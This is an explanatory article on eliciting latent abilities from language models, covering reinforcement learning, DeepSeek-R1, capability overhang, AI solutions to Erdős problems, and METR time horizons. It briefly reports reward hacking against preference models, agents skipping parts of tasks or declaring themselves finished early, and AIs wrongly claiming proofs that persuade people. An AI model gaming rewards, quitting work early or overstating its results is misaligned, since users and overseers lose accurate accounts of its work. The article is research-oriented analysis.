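# Eliciting hidden abilities from language models by self-play and distillation, and whether weak elicitation hides progress on open-ended tasks

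## What it means to elicit an ability from a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools, more computation at answer time, or light training. An ability is latent when the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) support it but ordinary prompting does not bring it out. Researchers use the term "under-elicitation" when measured performance falls well short of what feasible elicitation would reach.

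A test score depends on both the model and how it is used, which matters a great deal in safety work. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might do at a task once it is in use. Weak elicitation gives a bound that is too low. It can also hide progress, because a model that seems not to have improved at some kind of task may only have lacked the right method.

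### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's weights to make each actual next token more probable. The result is called a base model. One base model discussed below is DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

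Everything after that is post-training. Fine-tuning continues the same sort of learning on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts without being shown an answer, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

The version of RL that DeepSeek used shows the mechanics. For each question the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in this case. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

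$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The algorithm then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, with limits on how much the model can change in one step. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are wrong, their rewards are the same and the algorithm has no basis for favoring any of them, so this kind of RL needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

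### Why a model's default output need not be its best

Pretraining favours likely text, and a good deal of likely text is mediocre. Chen and colleagues (2021) gave a clear early demonstration in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, using Codex, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Python code. For each of 30 programming problems, they wrote a solution with one subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. They then gave Codex 158 problems, preceded by three correct examples, three buggy ones, or none.

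Codex wrote buggier code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained good ones, and the gap widened as the models got larger. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped a little. With no examples at all, the code was still significantly worse than with good ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, gives the obvious explanation that buggy code in the training text tends to precede more buggy code, so predicting another bug imitates that text more accurately.

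Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that strange input, which could have left Codex unable to write better code, explained much of the result, because the public code it learned from is full of such mistakes. Under their working definition, a model is capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or by another technique that draws out a latent ability instead of adding a new one. Whether a technique draws out an ability or adds one matters most to this definition, and it has to be tested separately.

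Post-training has since pushed chat models a long way towards trying to be useful, but imitation is still a problem. Redwood Research lists it among the reasons a model might underperform, and points out that the best strategy for a model may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that closely copied the humans might well have done worse.

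### The ladder of methods

The main means of elicitation run roughly from cheap to expensive.

1. Prompting costs a few sentences. Asking a model to think step by step was, for some years, enough to lift its scores on reasoning problems. The effects are hard to predict, however: Guo and colleagues found that putting worked examples in the prompt consistently made their finished model worse.
2. Several attempts cost more computation. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, and its attempts are independent, 64 attempts will contain a correct answer about 96% of the time. Someone still has to find it.
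3. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and further attempts. Building one takes engineering work but leaves the weights alone.
4. Fine-tuning changes the weights and needs good examples. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 for its R1 model, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems for which it sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones.
5. RL needs tasks, a way of scoring them and a great many attempts. The first DeepSeek run took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million.

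The order is not strict. A thousand attempts at every question, for millions of users, would cost far more than a small fine-tuning run.

A programming contest shows how much the second method can depend on finding the right attempt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that a model entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics scored 213 points when software chose which 50 of its many candidate programs to submit for each problem. Submitting 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could write programs good enough for the higher score, but the selection software could not pick them out under the contest's 50-submission limit.

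Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation the teacher is the same model with extra help, such as hints, more attempts or a filter that throws out bad answers.

Self-play is training in which copies of one model set each other tasks, compete with each other or judge each other. It produced superhuman players of chess and Go, games whose rules determine who wins.

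### Late 2024: a new method on a familiar kind of base

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The test that drew the most attention was AIME, a competition for strong American high-school math students. OpenAI reports that on the 2024 exams, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and re-ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

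OpenAI's announcement does not name the base model under o1, so those figures may reflect a better base model as well as the new training. DeepSeek's figures can isolate the effect of training because Guo and colleagues started from a known base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They gave it no human-written solutions and used RL to reward correct final answers and the required format for reasoning and answers. AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when they took the most common of several answers. The responses grew longer, and the model began to check its work and backtrack from failed approaches without being shown how.

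The base model was not a pure test of elicitation, because some of the web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, and it may have picked up some of their ability from those answers. Part of the gain also came as a jump at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum response length. The earlier limit had been too short for the model to show its full ability, which is a simple form of under-elicitation.

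Guo and colleagues conclude that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation. If so, the base models of 2024 had what researchers call an overhang, latent ability that a new method could release without a new base model. Others would say that the 5.3 million attempts taught the model a new ability. Either way, the jump came from a change in post-training, and a forecaster who had only watched how base models responded to prompts would have missed it.

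The gain was also uneven across tasks. Human raters who compared an early version of o1 with GPT-4o on open-ended prompts preferred o1 by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and before that at OpenAI, drew the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that most of this discussion now uses. In a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described "fuzzy" tasks that might have no single crisp answer, such as deciding which of two replies is better. His essay *Crisp and fuzzy tasks* followed in November. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on that essay and treats the two kinds of task as ends of a spectrum.

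A checkable task, which Leike calls a crisp task, is one whose result someone can verify easily and reliably, such as proving a theorem or writing code that has good tests. An open-ended task, such as working out what a research paper's findings imply or choosing a research direction, has no agreed, easy way to tell good results from bad.

"Fuzzy" is slightly broader than "open-ended" here. Bowkis and colleagues point out that judging whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down the rule, yet people do it easily and well. They also consider writing easy to supervise, and think models already write well because they were trained directly on human feedback. The difficult fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Much of research involves such tasks, and their historical example is the luminiferous aether, which physicists believed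 in for decades without good evidence.

RL favours tasks whose answers can be checked, because its training depends on the score. For mathematics, DeepSeek's program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the tests. Such rules take little enough compute to apply millions of times, and they leave relatively few ways for a wrong answer to pass as a right one. For general requests, the developers used a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answer people would prefer. This risks reward hacking, in which the first model gets better at earning high scores without doing the task the longer training runs. Guo and colleagues saw signs of this and used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step run.

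The speed of a check matters as well as its reliability. Software-engineering tasks take so long to evaluate that DeepSeek did little RL on them, and the finished model was not hugely better at them than its predecessor.

The scores at successive stages of R1's training show the bias. The RL stage aimed at reasoning raised AIME accuracy from 59% to 74%. The score on ArenaHard, which has a model judge answers to general user requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2, while the score on the similar AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8. A later stage that included preference rewards raised the ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of that rise may be skill at satisfying this kind of judge, because the reward model had learned from judgements made in ArenaHard's own prompt format. The rise therefore doesn't prove that open-ended ability improves as soon as someone trains for it.

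Human grading does not reliably elicit a model's best work once the task is hard enough. Redwood Research observes that if graders cannot tell a model's best work from its second best, training does not penalise the second best. Leike made a similar argument from experiments that trained a large model on a much smaller model's labels. At judging which answers are better, the large model ended up barely ahead of the small one. He suggested that people who supervise a model more able than themselves could likewise leave it severely under-elicited, though he stressed that this is an analogy, since people are not small models.

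### Three explanations for poor results on open-ended work

A model that does well on checkable tasks but badly at judging research ideas may lack the ability to judge them. Pretraining may not have supplied it, and RL on mathematics and code may not carry over. In that case better prompts and more attempts will do little, and progress will require new data or better base models. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives this some support. Leike wrote that his team at Anthropic had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research on supervising difficult work had focused on them for a good part of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels do not benefit from reasoning. That guess is as much about the choice of tasks as about the model, so his report is only modest evidence that the ability is missing.

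Alternatively, the model may have the ability, but nobody has elicited it. This was true of Codex when it was shown buggy examples and, according to DeepSeek, of its own base model before RL. The reasons RL favours checkable tasks also suggest more under-elicitation on open-ended tasks, where developers have had no comparable signal to train on. This is only an expectation, since a weak training signal is equally compatible with there being little hidden ability to elicit.

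Another possibility is that models are improving at open-ended work but the benchmarks don't detect it. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) examined benchmarks for tasks with unclear success criteria, such as following complex instructions. They found that the benchmarks covered a narrow range of what people ask for, that scores changed with the phrasing of an instruction, and that the metrics could not be compared with one another. Benchmarks with these flaws could easily hide a real gain, and could also show a gain where there was none.

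Measurement error can also make models look more capable than they are. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks as a group overstate what models can do because the tasks that are convenient to benchmark are largely the ones that make good RL environments. Its evidence is an impression that models do worse when people grade the work by hand. If the argument is right, the strong results on checkable tasks overstate the models' abilities, and part of the contrast with open-ended work comes from how testers choose their tasks.

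A capable model may do poorly at open-ended work because it lacks the ability, because it has the ability but needs a better method to elicit it, or because the ability is already improving but no one has a good way to measure it. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, in different proportions for different tasks, and one can make another harder to test. For example, without a trustworthy measure, a developer who did elicit better research judgement might not be able to tell.

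## The case that today's models hold much ability nobody has drawn out

People who think today's language models hold much unused ability first point out that developers study each model only briefly. By a rough count, OpenAI releases a new best model every three and a half months. Chinese companies, which publish more about their training, seem to produce a new flagship base model about every eight months. Once a better or cheaper model is out, developers have little reason to keep fine-tuning the old one or building scaffolds for it.

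The tasks developers care about also change. They mostly wanted good chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and have mostly wanted agents that write code in 2025 and 2026. A team that spent two years learning to get the best conversation out of one model would have finished just as demand shifted to coding agents.

Thousands of researchers spent years trying to get older models to do one task after another, including ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. On this view, the BERT family was probably the last whose abilities anyone fully drew out. The methods now available also include activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. More methods will probably follow, since the public had no reasoning models until late 2024 and it would be odd if training models to reason were the last method left to find.

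Proponents argue that companies haven't drawn out this ability because they work on whatever pays best, and so far building the next model has paid better than getting more from the last one. They compare this with computer chips, where for decades smaller transistors ran faster without the chip using more power for its area. Designers turned to multi-core processors only when that trend stopped. Multiple cores would have helped earlier, but easier gains were available. If AI is similar, the lack of work on old models is weak evidence of how much such work would find.

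A concrete version of the claim is that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the computation used in pretraining, could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research and development tasks. Most people who worry about AI risk would probably say this is false. But nobody has run anything like this experiment, and it is hard to know whether anyone could, without running it, set an upper limit on what the models can do.

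Since 2025, some people have used the same reasoning to warn that if companies race to the next model faster than they learn to use the current one, they will build up an overhang of unused ability that no test detects. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after OpenAI released it in 2020. Many safety plans rely on red lines, levels of ability at which a developer or government should stop or add safeguards. These plans assume that measured ability is close to real ability. If the overhang is large, a model could be well past a red line before a test detects that it has reached it. Critics reply that reinforcement learning has since drawn out most of the ability that was easy to reach.

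Each model is in use for only a short time, which is good evidence that few people have searched it hard for hidden abilities, but much weaker evidence that it has many. The comparison with BERT also overstates the neglect, because what people learn about prompting or RL on one model often works on the next, and researchers have studied language models as a class for far longer than any single one has been on sale. Cases in which someone got an unexpected result out of an existing model are better evidence of hidden abilities.

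### What better methods were worth in 2023

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such gains. They reviewed published techniques that developers apply after the initial training and sorted them into five kinds: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and generating better data for fine-tuning. The techniques help on different tasks, which makes the raw improvements hard to compare, so they converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique.

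In symbols, let $P(C)$ be the score of a plain model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and let $P^{+}(C)$ be the score of the same model with the technique added. The compute-equivalent gain is the number $g$ for which

$$P(gC) = P^{+}(C).$$

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test without a web browser and 50% with one. If reaching 50% without the browser would take five times the training computation, the browser has a gain of 5 on that test.

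Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that this makes the techniques hard to govern, because many people can afford to enhance a leading model without being able to afford to train one.

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which tries to project these gains forward, lists weaknesses in the unit itself and in its own reliance on an ill-defined "average task". It also calls for experiments on how well the techniques combine. Two techniques that each give a fivefold gain would give a 25-fold gain together if their gains multiplied, but only about a fivefold gain if they fixed the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so their review could not show how the gains combine.

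These figures show that the models of 2023 could do more than their plain scores suggested. Developers have since built tools, scaffolds and long reasoning into their ordinary products, so the figures don't show how much ability is hidden in the models of 2026.

Some people who train models describe their whole job as drawing out abilities the model already has. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine and spends the season improving everything around them. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. The essay's example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, with most of the pretraining unchanged. However, the essay counts a final stretch of pretraining on high-quality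 web pages as part of post-training, which could teach a model new abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

### A famous problem, solved twice

Something close to an experiment took place in May 2026, when a new model solved a famous mathematical problem and a mathematician then got an existing public model to solve it too.

The problem dates from 1946, when the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, with

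$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the total grows only a little faster than $n$ itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most mathematicians believed it.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. According to the announcement, the company had been trying the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and it was a general-purpose model with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold to search through proof strategies.

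The construction generalises Erdős's grid, which consists of numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with points from a sequence of larger and larger number systems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues shorten the proof and reflect on it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They report that the model produced its original argument in one go, and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation.

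Soon afterwards the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone with a subscription could use, to reproduce the result. The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) reports in *But Dumbo could already fly?* that, in the transcript, Ma told the model a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one. Hoel considers these prompts minimal and thinks a simple program could supply them.

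Anthropic reported a similar result with Claude Mythos, a model it had already announced in April. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, employees had separate copies each develop lines of attack, one copy summarise them, and a further group work from the summary. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly found that one too. Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, called the result a sign of "serious overhang" in mathematical discovery by AI. The mathematician Daniel Litt judged the Mythos result a bit worse than OpenAI's.

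### How much the hint gave away

Telling the model that the conjecture was false helped it a lot, because almost everyone who had worked on the problem had been trying to prove the conjecture true.

Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians behind the remarks, offers a way to think about its size. His research group at Cambridge has toyed with measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest useful set of hints takes $k$ bits to write down, and the expert then needs time $t$ to finish, the difficulty is roughly

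$$2^k + t.$$

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible strings of $k$ bits.

The first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. A book of standard hints could encode this in one bit, with 0 for "look for a counterexample" and 1 for "look for a proof". Gowers argues that the hint should count for more because it was so surprising. He had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. Learning something that had probability $p$ gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so an expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false would gain about 4.3 bits from learning that it was false.

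Another of the nine, Thomas Bloom, lists what a person needed to find the construction. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture even though Erdős had said he believed it, think it worthwhile to generalise the old grid to other number systems, and know enough of a specialised branch of number theory to finish. Ma's hint met the second requirement. It also made the third look more promising, since a person who knows that a better construction exists will naturally start from the best one so far. Melanie Matchett Wood goes further, and believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if it had started looking a month earlier and spent a similar amount of time. Without the model's proof, though, nobody had much reason to assemble such a group.

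Yet the hint did not give the answer away. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems, without success. He had even thought of letting the systems grow without limit, as the successful construction does, but was daunted because such attempts often fail. GPT-5.5 Pro still had to find a workable version and carry it through.

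Ma may also have helped by choosing which of the model's ideas to pursue. If the model offered four ideas and Ma picked the right one because the published proof pointed to it, that choice supplied another two bits. Having the model pursue every idea in turn, as Hoel suggests, would remove this help but would take more computation. Hoel also acknowledges that not everything is known about either Ma's run or OpenAI's.

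The reproduction is therefore strong evidence that a public model could carry out most of a major mathematical discovery before anyone noticed that it could, but weaker evidence that the model would have made the discovery alone.

### Old models as controls

Hoel uses the episode to question how much better the new model is. A company that announces a discovery by a new model implies that older models could not have made it, and testing that requires controls. Without them, the discovery might reflect a search across many problems until one could be solved, a problem that was easier than it looked, or slightly better elicitation. Hoel compares the new model with Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who believes he needs a magic feather to fly. The feather here is a sentence saying that the problem had been solved, and OpenAI's expensive training may have removed the need for it. Perhaps GPT-5.4 or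 GPT-5.3 could have made the discovery too. Hoel wants companies to check whether their existing models can replicate a discovery before they present it as a new ability.

*We didn't learn much from the IMO*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is an earlier example of such a check. It compared new models' gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad with what AI systems had done over the previous year. One system had already solved a problem of medium-to-hard difficulty, and older models seemed close. The essay therefore treats the medals as mainly a gain in reliability.

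Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's work on reasoning, responded to the unit distance reproduction by saying that the new model shifts the curve of intelligence and so makes discoveries of this kind easier. This is compatible with Hoel's point. For illustration, if an old model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a new one solves it once in ten, both can solve it, but the old model needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success and the new one needs about seven. Needing a hundredth as many attempts would matter to anyone using the model, even if it added nothing to what models can ever do.

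A good control would give the older model the same collection of problems, with the same prompt and the same amount of computation, and count its successes. OpenAI did part of this by measuring how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation. Ma and Anthropic chose the problem knowing that it could be solved, whereas OpenAI's model found it among many others. Litt observes that the best autonomous mathematics by AI has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May a system from Google DeepMind solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each.

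Hoel's sceptical argument also supports the overhang, because the less credit the new model deserves for the discovery, the more capable the old one must already have been. But Hoel also asks why many more mathematical problems weren't being solved if existing models were so close. More were solved that summer. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten further advances by a model called Astra. But Astra was unreleased at the time, so its results cannot show that the older models had been close.

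### Telling a model to keep going

Hobbyists had learned months earlier that what a model is told about a problem affects how well it does. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model made little headway when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to mislead it into treating the problem as easier than it was. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until the argument looked sound.

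Their first apparent success was on a problem that Erdős himself had resolved in 1977. But by 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another, and nobody could find an earlier proof. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom, who keeps the main list of Erdős problems, was surprised that most of the new results in this period came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though several AI companies were working on the same list. We would expect this if the models had more ability than their developers had yet put to use.

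With such prompting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture, which several mathematicians proposed in the 1970s, concerns graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. It states that if no single line's removal would cut off part of a graph from the rest, then some set of loops together uses every line exactly twice. The proof also shows that eight loops are always enough.

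OpenAI also published the prompt. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt included instructions to divide the work among as many as 64 parallel agents, not to dismiss the problem just because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. If all 64 agents worked for eight hours, they would spend 512 agent-hours on one question. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the effort. Many mathematicians have had trouble with models avoiding hard problems by pointing out that people have failed to solve them.

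The likely cause is imitation, which also made Codex write buggy code after buggy examples. Text about a famous open problem is full of failed attempts and almost never contains a solution, so a model that continues such text in the usual way will explain why the problem is hard. Sutherland suspects that a problem's reputation holds people back too, because experts and students spend less time on a problem once they believe it is difficult. The proof was short and needed few new ideas.

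This case does not isolate the effect of the prompt, because OpenAI published a successful run but no comparison between this prompt and a plain request. Some of the gain must come from the extra computation and the exchange of findings between agents. Sol was also a new model, so its success is not evidence of what older models could do. The run still suggests that a plain request would have understated Sol's ability, because models often stop early on problems of this kind.

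### What mathematics can and cannot show about open-ended work

All these discoveries came from tasks with checkable answers, so they show untapped ability in mathematics but only suggest it for open-ended work. A developer can let 64 agents work for eight hours because one correct proof is enough, and experts or a proof-checking program can recognise it among the failures. Checking takes care even in mathematics. Wood warns that the successful result leaves out all the times an AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. For a question such as which research direction to pursue, the same method would produce hundreds of proposals, with no comparable way to pick the best.

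Neither proof tests whether models have more hidden ability on open-ended work because it lacks a good training signal. The unit distance discovery did involve some judgement, though. Deciding to look for a counterexample when nearly every expert believed the conjecture took research taste, meaning skill at judging which ideas are good before the results are in. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, noticed that OpenAI's model spent a large majority of its reasoning on trying to build a counterexample. He took this as a sign of some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a leaning towards constructions. GPT-5.5 Pro, the public model, came up with its own ideas for the construction, but Ma had already told it which side of the question was right, so it did not have to take the step closest to open-ended judgement.

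## The case that little is hidden and open-ended work is a real weakness

The main reply to the overhang argument dates from 2025. Its author's best guess was that unused ability had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4's release in 2023, because large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) had since elicited most of the ability that was easy to reach. If a model tries a good approach even occasionally, RL should strengthen it, which leaves less for a clever prompt to uncover.

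This covers only the kinds of task that developers train on. The author accepted that models' abilities might still be under-elicited on messy real-world work, where goals are hard to check, but proposed a way to estimate a rough upper limit on how much.

### A ceiling from the tasks used in training

Comparing different kinds of task requires a common scale. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, uses the time a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in expert time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes an expert four hours.

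Let $R$ be a model's horizon on the kinds of task it was trained on with RL, $M$ its measured horizon on messy tasks, and $M^*$ its horizon on messy tasks under the best feasible elicitation. The argument has three steps.

1. RL has brought the model close to its best on the trained tasks, at least for the amount of computation it spends per answer. No other method would push $R$ much higher.
2. Even with ideal elicitation, the model would do no better on messy tasks than it does on trained ones, so $M^* \le R$.
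3. Better elicitation could therefore lengthen the horizon on messy tasks by at most the ratio of the two measured horizons:

$$\frac{M^*}{M} \le \frac{R}{M}$$

Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours on trained coding tasks and two hours on messy ones. Better elicitation could then lengthen its horizon on messy tasks at most fourfold, and might not lengthen it at all.

The ceiling rests on the assumption that messy tasks are no easier for the model than trained tasks of the same length. That is usually a cautious assumption, because the model attempted the trained tasks millions of times with a clear score. It could fail where pretraining gave the model a lot of ability that RL never touched. Task length is also measured in human time, which is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. The reply admits that working out how ability carries over from one kind of task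 to another is not trivial.

The claim that RL has brought out nearly everything models can do on trained tasks is also open to doubt. Mathematics is among the subjects best suited to RL, yet OpenAI still told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up on the cycle double cover conjecture.

The reply also allowed for exceptions. A determined effort might elicit much more help with biological weapons from a model than ordinary use does, which would make models with public weights more dangerous than they appear. A model might also be superhuman at something narrow that nobody has learned to use, though the author had seen little sign of this in 2025. The May 2026 reproduction of the unit distance result looks like such a case.

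### Paying for more thinking

RL can be expected to bring out only what a model can do with roughly as much computation per answer as it used in training. Someone could spend far more on each answer, even matching or well exceeding what a person would be paid for the same work. The reply's author guessed that this might show today what models would otherwise be able to do in 6 to 12 months, but at a price impractical for most purposes. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was already fairly expensive, and the returns from adding more computation with existing methods did not look impressive. One objector pointed out that a setting can be a sensible use of money even if spending far more would still improve the results.

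Six to twelve months is also a lot at the recent pace. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from early 2026 about software engineering (SWE), puts the doubling time of METR's horizon in 2025 at about three and a half months. At that rate, the horizon becomes about 3 times as long in 6 months and 11 times as long in 12. A government worried about what a rich and determined group could do with a model can't ignore a gain of that size, even if it costs too much to matter to a company choosing a coding assistant.

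### A twentyfold gap between kinds of software task

In the same post, the author says ability is spread more unevenly across tasks than expected. The post considers software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check and that require no ideas beyond those already on the internet, such as the typical case of writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. The author estimates that on 1 March 2026 public models, if well elicited and given a budget similar to what a person would cost, had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. The author had expected this to be four times their horizon on METR's tasks, but estimates that it is about 20 times and thinks well over 100 times is plausible.

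Some of the evidence comes from the author's trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and similar models. Two of the trials were software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance, and some later reminders to keep going, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, but one of the programs matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects.

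The factor of 20 is uncertain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and when a model succeeds at almost every task, the few remaining failures are a poor basis for estimating its horizon. Still, the author expected a fourfold gap, and measurement error is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

Agents do so well on these tasks because they can write a set of tests, run the program against it, fix what fails and repeat. A bad decision costs some time but rarely ruins the project, because a test sooner or later exposes it. When there is nothing to test against, the same bad decision stays in the work. The author therefore ranks tasks by who can check them:

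1. tasks that the AI can easily and cheaply check for itself as it works;
2. tasks that developers can check when they train or test a model, but that the AI cannot easily check as it works;
3. tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

The author judges that performance drops much more from the top level to the middle than from the middle to the bottom. This may be the best argument that open-ended work is a real weakness. If models did badly at such work mainly because developers had no good signal to train on, they should do much better at the middle level, where a signal exists, than at the bottom. A small difference suggests that models benefit most from being able to find and correct mistakes as they work, and no prompt can supply a set of tests for whether a research direction is worth a year of someone's time.

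However, the author gives no figures for the middle and bottom levels, and the comparison assumes that developers have trained heavily on middle-level tasks, which they may not have done. Many tasks that developers could check are presumably slow or expensive to check, as software engineering was for DeepSeek. If training has mostly neglected these tasks too, the two levels would look alike regardless of how much ability was hidden.

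The ranking also affects the ceiling. Redwood's author thinks that models' horizon on tasks randomly chosen from the daily work of AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If $R$ is the horizon on easily checked software and $M$ is the horizon on this daily work, $R/M$ is between 40 and 60. A ceiling that high rules out very little. Middle-level tasks would give a tighter ceiling, because success on them doesn't depend on a test suite that the messy task lacks, but nobody has published horizons for them.

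### Judgement that improves slowly

According to Redwood Research, poor taste often holds agents back on the remaining tasks, with taste meaning the ability to make reasonable calls when the answer isn't obvious. The author thinks agents' taste is quite bad in many fields and is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents.

One possible explanation, the author suggests, is that taste comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the particular field, and does not carry over well between fields. Pretraining may improve two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, so in a field without much RL, taste would need two or three years to improve as much as other abilities do in one. This explanation fits the slow progress that Leike reported on hard fuzzy tasks.

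The author saw the problem most clearly when trying to automate research. In one trial, agents tried to improve a piece of AI development that people had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, far less than on the software projects. They were not very good at finding promising ideas, deciding which to investigate or dividing their effort among them, and they spent most of the time on small adjustments. On modest AI safety projects, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. The author often got round this by having the agents work much more thoroughly, which made the results more useful but did not improve the agents' choices.

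Several runs with different prompts and scaffold settings gave surprisingly similar results. We would expect this if better instructions could elicit little more ability, but all the variations came from one person's system.

Some failures in these trials were not due to poor judgement. Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task, and agents tended to declare themselves finished before trying anything hard. The author suggests that some of what looked like stupidity may come from bad incentives in RL. A model that stops early because training rewarded stopping early has more ability than it shows. Better prompts and scaffolding corrected much of this, but the author had less success improving taste. These are also one person's impressions from a handful of projects, not a direct test of research taste.

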